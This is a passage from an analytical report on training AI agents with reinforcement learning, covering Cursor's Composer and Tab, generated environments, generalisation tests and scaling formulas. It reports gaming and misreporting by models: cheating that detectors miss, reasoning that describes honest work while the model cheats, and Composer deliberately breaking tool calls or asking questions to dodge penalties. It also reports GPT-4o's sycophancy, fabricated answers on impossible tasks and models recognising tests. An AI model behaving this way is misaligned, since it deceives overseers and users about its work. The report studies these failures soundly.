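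Penalising detected cheating makes the detector part of the verifier, so the detector's errors become errors in the reward. Suppose two of eight attempts at the mug task cheat and the other six fail. If the verifier accepts both cheats, GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73. If a detector catches one and sets its reward to zero, the other's advantage rises to +2.65. Training then pushes the policy towards ways of cheating that the detector misses.

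OpenAI warns of this danger when developers train against a model's written reasoning or its internal signals. The reasoning can also become misleading when developers don't train against either. In a few of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model led to more attempts in which the model cheated while its reasoning described an honest solution. To measure how much cheating remains, developers therefore need at least one detector that is not used in training.

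Changing the instructions is easy, but the results are inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B with six versions of the instructions, ranging from forbidding cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when asked to. On two tests, wider misbehaviour was highest with instructions that permitted cheating, the opposite of what inoculation prompting is meant to achieve. A strong warning against cheating also failed when Yudelson and Ivanov added it partway through training. Cheating fell briefly, then returned because it still earned reward.

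Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* accepts that developers will not prevent all cheating. It tentatively proposes that they deliberately give the model a harmless form of reward-seeking, in the hope that flawed training would strengthen this instead of something more dangerous. This would mean creating a tendency that other developers are trying to avoid.

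More realistic environments make a test harder to recognise, so Cursor's practice of training in a close copy of its own product should help. But realistic environments cost more, and they don't address metagaming directly. According to OpenAI, a model can reason about a possible monitor without first deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

Newer models do not reliably cheat less. In an evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, the research group METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely writing expected test answers into their code and playing down problems, though still somewhat incoherently. When a new model does cheat less on a test, as the released version of o3 did on falsifying records, the developer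 still has to rule out that the model has learned to recognise the test.

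## Retraining deployed agents from real use

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when a practice environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. An agent that learns from its work for real customers has no fake environment to recognise. But the developer can no longer use a verifier or reset the environment, and has to infer from people's reactions whether the agent did well.

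### A model that learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor first tried this with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

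$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth showing (+0.15), while one with a 10% chance is not (−0.15). The model only has to learn whether *p* is above 25%, not estimate it exactly. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter for the same problem, which the programmer Parth Thakkar examined in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to withhold suggestions, since it already represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can.

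The training method needs fresh data. It estimates how to change the weights θ from the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the suggestion, *R* is its reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The average runs over suggestions from the *current* policy. After an update, the suggestions already collected come from a policy that no longer exists, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions to that. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

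The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This interrupts users less, but it is little evidence that the model got better at writing code.

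GRPO does not suit data from real use because each request gets one suggestion and one reaction, which leaves no group of attempts to compare (RLinf, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, 2025). RLinf, an open-source project that rebuilt Cursor's method, instead used a version of PPO without the critic network and relied on PPO's limit on each update to keep training stable.

RLinf's editor plugin counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still considering it. RLinf had too few real users to train on, so it used a language model to score the suggestions instead. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same series. This shows that the algorithm can raise a judge's score, but not whether programmers would have liked the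 suggestions.

### The five-hour loop

Composer edits whole files and runs commands, so people's reactions to it are harder to interpret than a single keypress. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens of interactions.
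3. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training software works out how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
5. Cursor tests the new version for regressions, meaning things it now does worse, on several test suites including CursorBench.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose users complain that Composer writes overlong comments in their code, and one update shortens them. Another update on the same data, which still contain the long comments and the complaints, would shorten them again, perhaps until useful ones disappear.

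Fresh data are still noisy. A user may delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one because nobody has tested it yet. With only one attempt per request, poor work can also look good because the request was easy. Cursor needs large batches to average out this noise.

The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

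| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Part of the drop in dissatisfied messages could come from the shorter waits.

It takes a lot of users to detect changes this small. Cursor does not give the starting rates, so assume that 10% of interactions led to a dissatisfied message and that the fall of 3.13% is relative. The rate then drops to 9.687%, a difference δ of 0.313 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the number of interactions needed in each arm of the test is

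$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.00313^2} \approx 147{,}000$$

This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the interactions are independent. A real test would need more interactions because one person's reactions tend to resemble each other. A product with 10,000 interactions a day would have to run the test for about a month.

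Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of interactions needed. If a single five-hour update brought a tenth of the improvement, each arm would need 14.7 million interactions, so even Cursor would struggle to confirm that each release is better than the last. The regression tests can stop a release that is clearly worse, and a longer live comparison can measure the combined effect of many small updates.

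### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. The first was to deliberately make an invalid tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one.

Discarding examples with broken calls can make an agent more likely to produce them. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded broken call effectively scores 0. Each failed honest attempt makes similar attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to broken calls, which are never penalized. Tab learned to show nothing for the same reason, but here nobody wanted the agent to opt out. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, as Wang and colleagues do in their generated environments.

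The second way Composer exploited the reward was by asking questions instead of editing code. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid being penalised for risky code by not writing any. For example, if a programmer asked it to change how the mug shop stores addresses, Composer could ask whether old orders should keep the old address. That may be a good question, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became less rewarding than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

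Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. SynthAgent, which trains agents with simulated users, can reward only the necessary questions because its generator hides the details that the agent must ask about. With a real user, nobody has a list of the questions the agent should ask.

### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues admit that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real use, because the agent can exploit every part of the system, from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. Cursor can then treat each hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training.

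Their own examples support this only weakly. Cursor found that its agent was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, and the reward drawn from users had encouraged the agent to ask them. They don't explain how Cursor discovered the broken calls.

They also say the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, but users can react only to what they notice. If Composer writes the mug shop's `create_order` function without a check for negative quantities, the programmer may keep it for months. A reward based on whether edits survive would then be high, and training would reinforce the mistake long before an order for −3 mugs revealed it.

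A well-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

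OpenAI believes the ratings contributed to the sycophancy along with other changes in the update, including changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of people who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because users had responded well. If the reward and the test both measure whether people like the replies, the test is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please them too much.

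The episode also partly supports Cursor's view, because wider use exposed the fault, though only after OpenAI had given the model to everyone. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Coding agents are probably less able to please people with bad work, because a programmer can run the code. Cursor's claim is most convincing for faults that show up straight away, such as a program that won't start, and much less convincing for security holes or working code that will be hard to change later.

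OpenAI decided to make sycophancy tests part of its release process, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it takes too long to measure to provide a new reward every five hours.

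### Learning from corrections

When a programmer corrects a model's suggestion, the correction shows what the right code was, while a rejection shows only that the suggestion was wrong. For example, the model might suggest `product.stock = quantity` and the programmer might change it to `product.stock -= quantity`. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion model at Tencent.

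Echo saves the code before and after the cursor at each completion request. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo takes the code now between those two parts as the correct completion. This is often far too long for one suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request. Further checks remove unsuitable examples, and the code-completion model is trained to produce the remaining completions directly.

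With Echo, Dong and colleagues raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. They collected the training data from developers at Tencent Cloud, but the improvement carried over to outside users, and performance was still rising as they added data. Part of the gain may come from shorter suggestions, since Echo trains the model to make ones a person can check in seconds.

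This method depends less on a fast cycle, because a correct line of code remains correct after the model changes. But it does depend on the programmer correcting the model's mistakes. If someone accepts a faulty suggestion without reading it and moves on, the mistake becomes a training example, so Dong and colleagues go too far in calling the code that remains "irrefutable ground truth".

Customer-support systems such as *Agent-in-the-Loop* can collect better corrections because trained staff see the agent's suggestions before customers do. Their retraining cycle is slower than Cursor's, but when staff mark a gap in the agent's knowledge, that is easier to act on than a customer leaving the chat.

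### Turning failures into practice

To let an agent retry a job it got wrong, a developer has to rebuild the situation. Suppose a customer complains that a mug went to an old address. The developer could copy the shop's database tables as they stood before the order, replace the customer's details with invented ones, and write a verifier that checks for the current address. The agent could then attempt the order eight times without shipping anything. This takes longer than recording a complaint, and it works only if the developer can reconstruct what the agent saw.

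The customer's side of the conversation is the hardest part to rebuild. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that simulates users based on SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Because SWE-Chat records which user wrote each message, the system can build profiles of how different people respond. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, drafts and checks the profiles, then plays the users in new conversations about programming problems from an existing RL dataset.

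Each conversation becomes a training prompt that ends at the user's last message, and the model being trained writes only the final reply. Any number of attempts can start from the same point. But the agent gets no practice steering the conversation before that point, and the method reintroduces the simulated-user errors that Cursor had wanted to avoid by using real people.

Cursor has since combined records of real use with built environments. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, showing how developers work with code, tools and agents. For RL, engineers specified difficult problems and how to verify the solutions, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environments. Cursor doesn't say in the announcement whether live reactions also served as rewards.

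Training on product data can also compromise the tests. An earlier copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the code from the data for future models and left CursorBench out of the announced results. In the Composer loop, Cursor uses CursorBench to help decide whether a new version is fit for release, so a similar leak could lead it to release a worse version.

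### When the reaction comes hours later

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but agents increasingly work alone for much longer. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes the company's later model, which had an RL run weighted towards problems that take many hours.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. This feedback also arrives too late for a five-hour loop. If a task takes six hours, Cursor may have replaced the version that started it before the user sees the result. The company would then have to release new versions less often or train on older data, which risks the over-optimisation it wanted to avoid.

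Long tasks also make live comparisons expensive. On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7 takes an average of 110 steps and costs $10.19 per task at its highest reported effort. At that rate, the 294,000 interactions in the earlier example would cost about $3 million, although customers would pay for most of that through their normal use. If clearer feedback doubled the measurable difference between two versions, the test would need only a quarter as many tasks.

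Even a clear judgment of success or failure doesn't show which of the 110 steps caused the result, so one bad decision in the first ten minutes can lower the reward for all the sensible work that followed.

### Whose work ends up in the data

Records of real use contain people's code, messages and sometimes passwords. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on users' data if they turn on a setting called Privacy Mode. If the setting is off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and editor actions. ConductAtlas, which archives company policies, recorded the same terms on 9 September 2026.

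GitHub trains on data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The policy covers what people type into GitHub's AI tools and what the tools return, including code snippets. GitHub excludes business accounts and does not train on the stored contents of private repositories.

Such settings protect people only if the software collects what they think it collects. In July 2026, a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was sending entire repositories to the company's storage. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI promised to delete everything, but customers whose files contained passwords may still have to change those passwords.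 If a company has already trained a model on such files, deleting them does not remove their effect on the model's weights.

A user's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the data. A programmer at the mug shop might agree to share a debugging session that contains the addresses of customers who haven't consented.

Consent rules also affect what the agent learns. If they exclude businesses but not individuals, the data will probably contain many small personal projects and few of the large, old programs that companies maintain. A reward based on these users' reactions will favour what suits them. Echo's success with outside users suggests that this bias can be mild, at least for code completion.

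Usage data is biased even when users consent to its collection, because people give an agent only the work they trust it with. Suppose 80% of requests are small edits, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and 20% are database migrations, which it gets right 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 82%. If users start doing migrations by hand, the rate rises to 95% even though the agent hasn't improved. Retraining then gets no new data on migrations, so the agent has little chance to get better at them and users have no reason to try again.

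The reverse can happen when the agent improves, because people start to trust it with harder work and its success rate falls. An A/B test of two versions avoids both distortions because random assignment gives each a similar mix of users and tasks. It still can't measure how either version would do on tasks that users don't give the agent.

This is acceptable for some purposes. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product, and Jackson and colleagues hope to use the same loop to adapt Composer to particular organisations. A company that wants customers to give its agent new kinds of work must first train the agent on that work elsewhere, usually by building an environment for it.

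## Testing for overfitting to the generator

An agent trained in a generated shop can learn how shops work or learn patterns specific to the generator that built it. Both will raise its score in that generator's environments, but the generator-specific patterns won't help it use a real retailer's software. An agent that relies on those patterns has *overfitted to the generator*.

Some of the generator's habits come from the developers' instructions. Szot and colleagues tell their generator to name the app in every task, keep the request to one or two sentences, build the difficulty around a single constraint, and use consistent identifiers throughout the database. These rules help produce tasks that work, but an agent trained only on these tasks may never encounter a customer who appears in the records twice. Song and colleagues add that EnvScaler's environments don't imitate the delays,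 network problems and error patterns of real systems, and that model-generated business rules may differ from a real company's.

Clear error messages can be misleading too. In the mug shop, `create_order` either places the order or returns an error with the reason it failed. An agent can learn from this that an error means no order was placed and that it is safe to try again. But a real shop's connection may time out just after the shop has recorded the order, and the same agent would then retry and buy a second mug.

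### Four tests, each further from training

Developers can look for this kind of overfitting with a ladder of held-out tests:

| Held-out test | Example | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in familiar environments | Return the teapot in the practice shop | The agent memorised tasks or answers |
| New environments from the same generator | Book an appointment at a generated clinic | It learned particular apps, with their tools and data |
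| Environments from another generator | Buy a mug in a shop that a different pipeline wrote | It learned its own generator's habits |
| Real tools | Buy a mug through a real retailer's interface | It relies on something that generated worlds share, such as tidy data |

Human-made benchmarks such as τ²-bench and AppWorld fall between the last two tests, since people designed them but their tools are still simulations.

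The tests differ in difficulty, so a lower score on one of them doesn't prove that the agent overfitted. It is better to run the untrained model on every test as well and compare what training added. Szot and colleagues' results allow this, because they kept four generated apps out of training and also used outside benchmarks. One of these, ASTRA-Bench, tests assistants that have to use a person's own data. The table shows their 9-billion-parameter model before and after training on the full dataset, in percent, along with the share of the original failures that training removed:

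| Test | Untrained | Trained | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps from the same generator | 1.5 | 64.0 | 63% |
| AppWorld, harder part | 26.4 | 77.0 | 69% |
| BFCLv3, multi-turn part | 39.3 | 53.6 | 24% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8 | 76.8 | 18% |

By this measure, the training carried over fully to AppWorld but much less to the other two benchmarks. Even these figures may overstate the transfer, because Szot and colleagues ran every benchmark through the interface and prompt used in training. The agent acts by writing short Python programs, a format they took largely from AppWorld. The tests therefore changed the tools and data, but not how the agent accesses them.

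Hardly anyone tests agents in environments from a different generator than the one that produced their training data, though Szot and colleagues' comparison includes one case. They trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, NVIDIA's collection of 335,000 simulated recordings of tool use, and tested them in their own held-out apps. The 4B model's score rose from 0.3% to 1.0%, and the 9B model's fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. Overfitting may not be the main cause of these low scores, since training on the NVIDIA data also made the models worse in four of six comparisons on outside benchmarks. Szot and colleagues attribute the poor results to the short, simple tasks in the NVIDIA data.

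Endless Terminals reports the widest gap so far. Training raised the score on held-out generated tasks by more than 40 points, but the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was only about one task.

### Ten environments were worse than none

Wang and colleagues used RL to train their 4B agent in 10, 100 and 526 of the Agent World Model environments. With 10, the agent became much worse than before training, which they attribute to overfitting. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

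The agent may have overfitted to the tasks as much as to the apps. The full training set has about 6.3 tasks per environment, so ten environments would hold about 63 tasks, fewer than one batch of 64. If the run lasted the usual 96 steps, the agent would have practised each task almost 100 times instead of about twice. A run with ten environments and 330 tasks in each would show whether having too few apps is harmful by itself.

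Song and colleagues saw no such damage with SFT. They trained a 4B model on recordings from increasing numbers of environments, up to 140. Scores on two outside benchmarks rose most with the first 20 environments, then kept rising more slowly. Imitation may be safer than RL when environments are few, because the recordings show a stronger model's general way of working, while RL reinforces whatever happens to succeed in those few apps.

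They also tested whether an agent needs to practise on subjects like those in the test. They ranked the training environments by how closely their topics and tools resembled BFCLv3's, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. The two scored almost the same, and both clearly beat the untrained model's 25.4%. So the agents seem to have learned something more general than facts about particular subjects. But both halves came from the same generator, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the agents also learned patterns specific to that generator.

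Measures of variety also miss behavior that environments share. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions across their environments and almost no overlap in tool names, and new environments kept adding new topics as the collection grew. However, two apps that share no code can still both return a helpful explanation for every mistake.

### Which skills carried over

In Wang and colleagues' tests, EnvScaler's agents gained about 13 points on τ²-bench at both model sizes, more than Agent World Model's agents did. But they scored an average of 8.9 points lower than the untrained models on BFCLv3 and 1.4 points lower on MCP-Universe. This looks like a clear case of learning one benchmark's kind of task at the expense of others, and Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-bench.

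The details fit that explanation less well. On MCP-Universe, the 4B agent solved only about three fewer tasks and the 8B agent about two fewer. Almost all of the fall on BFCLv3 came from the 8B agent. Its multi-turn score rose slightly, but its single-turn calls got worse, probably because it had never practised using Wang and colleagues' two-tool interface. Dependence on a familiar interface is a weakness, but developers can fix it more easily than a lack of general skill.

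The gains of Agent World Model's agents need the same scrutiny. On the two single-turn parts of BFCLv3, the 8B agent improved by 21 and 14 points, but on the multi-turn part it improved by only 1. Wang and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Gain on BFCLv3 | Gain on τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.7 | 9.3 |
| Medium | 15.3 | 6.2 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 4.5 |

On BFCLv3, then, the agent mostly learned to make correct calls through an interface it had practised. Its more even gains on τ²-bench are better evidence that it also learned to work through longer tasks.

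### One agent, three sets of scores

An agent's score also depends on who tests it. The next table compares three reports of scores on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 for untrained Qwen3 models and EnvScaler's versions of them. Szot and colleagues took their figures from earlier work.

| Reported by | 4B untrained | 4B EnvScaler | 8B untrained | 8B EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 25.4 | 38.0 | 28.9 | 41.9 |
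| Wang and colleagues | 39.4 | 37.6 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| Szot and colleagues | 33.5 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

According to Song and colleagues, EnvScaler raised the 8B model's score by 13 points. Wang and colleagues measured a gain of about 1 point for the 8B model and a loss for the 4B model. The untrained 8B model's score varies by 15 points between reports, so the interface, prompt and settings must account for that difference.

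Comparing scores from different papers is therefore nearly worthless unless the gap is very large. Szot and colleagues' 8B agent scored 55.6% on this test, 3.7 points above EnvScaler's. But they measured only their own agent and copied EnvScaler's score, and the scores for EnvScaler's 8B agent vary by 10 points across the table. Comparisons within one paper are safer if the same team tested every agent in the same way and no agent had more training on the test's format than the others.

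### Transfer to real services

DeepSeek ran one of the cleaner tests of transfer while developing V3.2. Its generated tasks were hard enough to be useful, since on a sample of 50, the model that had written them solved only 12% and the best commercial model solved 62%. The company then took a version of V3.2 that had gone through SFT and trained it with RL on the generated tasks alone. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on two benchmarks of real tool servers, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model whose RL covered only search and programming did not improve on these benchmarks.

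That last comparison suggests the gains came from practising with generated tools and not simply from more RL, though the two models may differ in other ways. DeepSeek also ran the MCP benchmarks in its own test environment, whose search and browser tools may differ slightly from the official ones.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon tested transfer with Agent World Model's publicly available environments while training a 106-billion-parameter model. They started with the 10,000 published tasks and dropped those that neither their model nor a stronger one had ever solved. They then dropped those that their model solved reliably or never, which left about 2,000.

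They also changed the training set-up by listing all the tools in the agent's instructions and having it call them by name, instead of using Wang and colleagues' two-tool interface. They compute the reward with code alone, because the filter had already removed many of the broken tasks that an LLM judge would have had to excuse.

During training, the score on held-out Agent World Model tasks rose along with the reward. The outside tests improved as well:

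| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (real services) | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| τ²-bench, retail part | 74.0 | 83.8 |

Scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose a little. Since the agent no longer used the two-tool interface, familiarity with it can't explain the gains. On MCP-Atlas, Wang and colleagues' own 8B agent had passed only 6.2% of the tasks. The same environments may help a larger model more, or the filtering may have caused the difference.

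However, the model's nine million SFT examples included recordings made with real tool servers and a collection built around τ²-bench, though Chang and colleagues found no overlap with the test questions. RL may partly have improved skills the model had already learned from those examples. The result is good evidence that generated tasks can add to training with real tools, but weaker evidence that they can replace it.

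The team also warns against comparing the 83.8 on τ²-bench with the score of their finished model, because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer for the first score and Sonnet 5 for the second.

### Changing the tools on purpose

When an agent does badly with real tools, it is hard to tell whether unfamiliar names, strange errors or harder tasks caused it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu et al., 2026) separated some of these causes by changing one feature of a practice environment at a time.

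The environment has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, along with their phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. The researchers replaced the places' real names with random letters so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and tested both versions on 880 others. Where they altered three tools separately, the table gives the average of the three results, in percent:

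| Change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool has a new name with the same meaning | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool has a random code for a name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name now belongs to a different function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool returns nothing, but another tool would work | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Tool returns an error, but another tool would work | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Error message names the tool to use instead | 57.3 | 89.1 |
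| Lookups run in the opposite direction | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical registration instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The model trained with RL handled new names well, and even a new subject. The SFT model relied more on familiar names. In one test, the tool that used to return ticket prices kept its name, but its new description said that it calculated service fees. A new tool returned the ticket prices, yet the SFT model often kept calling the old one. When an error message named the tool to use instead, the SFT model often continued as if the first call had worked and made up the result.

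Both models did badly when the lookups were reversed, for example when a tool that had turned a phone number into a name now turned a name into a phone number. They tended to follow the order they had practised, even though the descriptions gave the new one. After 600 steps of SFT, the model solved only 15.1% of these tasks, while the untrained model solved 20.2%. The score then jumped to 39.7% by step 800 for no obvious reason, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

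Between steps 40 and 280 of RL, accuracy rose from 54% to 91% on the unaltered tasks and from 48% to 69% when familiar names were given to different functions. Lv and colleagues describe robustness as declining during training, which is true only in a relative sense, because the gap widened but the later model was still more accurate with the altered tools.

Stopping when a task can't be completed is harder. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the SFT model reported that it couldn't complete the task in only 0.2% of cases. The RL model usually detected the failure but often made up an answer anyway, probably because every task in its training had one.

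The researchers then replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service, retrained both models and saw the same patterns. This makes it less likely that the weaknesses come from the simulation, although the other 11 tools were still simulated.

When altered examples made up 30% of the SFT data, the loss of accuracy in the ticket-price test shrank from 50% to 4%, and the model recognised 99.6% of the impossible tasks. Each kind of altered example mostly fixed the weakness it resembled. Examples with fatal errors taught the model to stop but did little for renamed tools, for instance, though renaming tools also helped with reversed lookups. A developer therefore still has to guess how real tools will differ, but a generator can easily produce many of the likely differences. Some practice shops could return bare error codes, and others could time out after recording an order.

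### A scaling law for generated data

Besides altering existing apps, a generator can produce more of them, or more tasks and data for each. To find out which is the best use of a fixed number of tasks, Szot and colleagues trained 849 models of four sizes on different mixtures. They varied four quantities:

- *A*, the number of apps, from 8 to 64
- *T*, the number of instructions per app
- *S*, the number of different starting databases per instruction
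- *D*, the number of batches of records in each database, where one batch contains the essentials and the rest are mainly distractions

The total number of tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*. With 64 to 512 tasks, concentrating them in 8 apps worked best. From 4,096 tasks upwards, 64 apps were clearly better. The apps still had unused functionality, since even 1,024 tasks in one app used only about half of its tools. Similarly, one database per instruction was best for up to 512 tasks, and four were best above 4,096.

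Szot and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the predicted score:

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A \cdot S \cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 (it is not the standard deviation in GRPO). The left-hand factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and data, and the right-hand factor is how much of that ceiling the agent reaches with *T* instructions per app. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model size. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than the untrained model, and 1 means it does as well as the best model in the study.

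Two ways of spending 32,768 tasks show how the formula works. One recipe has 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and *D* = 2. The other has 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and *D* = 4. For the 9B model, the fitted constants are $c_0$ = −0.25, $c_A$ = 0.236, $b_0$ = −0.41, $b_T$ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46, which gives:

| | 32 apps × 1,024 × 1 | 64 apps × 128 × 4 |
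|---|---|---|
| *A* × *S* × *D* | 64 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling | σ(1.17) = 0.76 | σ(2.11) = 0.89 |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Predicted score | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Cutting the instructions from 1,024 to 128 per app lowers performance only slightly, because the agent had already learned most of what more instructions could teach it. The greater variety of apps raises the performance the agent can reach by much more.

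Szot and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the three quarters of the runs that used the least compute, then predicting the scores of the rest. The held-out runs used up to 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

The agents trained with the two recipes scored as follows, in percent, with the 32-app recipe first in each cell:

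| Model | AppWorld, harder part | ASTRA-Bench | BFCLv3, multi-turn | New apps, same generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.4 → 45.0 | 71.1 → 72.3 | 44.9 → 48.8 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| 9B | 53.0 → 56.2 | 74.2 → 75.5 | 47.5 → 49.9 | 56.0 → 63.0 |
| 27B | 73.8 → 74.1 | 77.3 → 79.3 | 59.6 → 61.5 | 64.0 → 68.0 |

The recipe with more variety won all twelve comparisons, but its average advantage was 5.2 points in new apps from the same generator and only 2.5 points on the outside benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of apps, since the winning recipe had more databases and more distracting records too. That recipe needs a quarter as many instructions but twice as many apps and twice as many batches of data, and the formula doesn't count the resources needed to generate these.

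Quantity mattered as well as variety. The 27B model scored 80.2% on ASTRA-Bench before training, higher than after training with either recipe. On the easier part of AppWorld, the 4B model scored 47.5% before training and 47.0% after training with the better recipe. Four passes through the full set of 458,752 tasks raised its score to 81.0%.

The formula is best read as a description of one generator, because the score it predicts is measured on AppWorld and on new apps from that same generator. It also treats apps, databases and distracting records as interchangeable, so doubling any of them raises the ceiling equally. In practice, adding more distracting records probably can't always substitute for adding new apps. Szot and colleagues fitted the formula to SFT runs, and the best balance could be different with RL, where an agent attempts each task many times.

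A check with SimSAT, a generator that simulates its tools, showed the same general pattern. Adding apps did not help with 128 to 512 tasks but did help with 1,024. The researchers did not test the full formula on SimSAT. The formula also leaves out any tendency of varied training to encourage reward-seeking, and the quality of the verifiers, which Yao and colleagues consider more important than the number of environments.

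### Losing variety over repeated rounds

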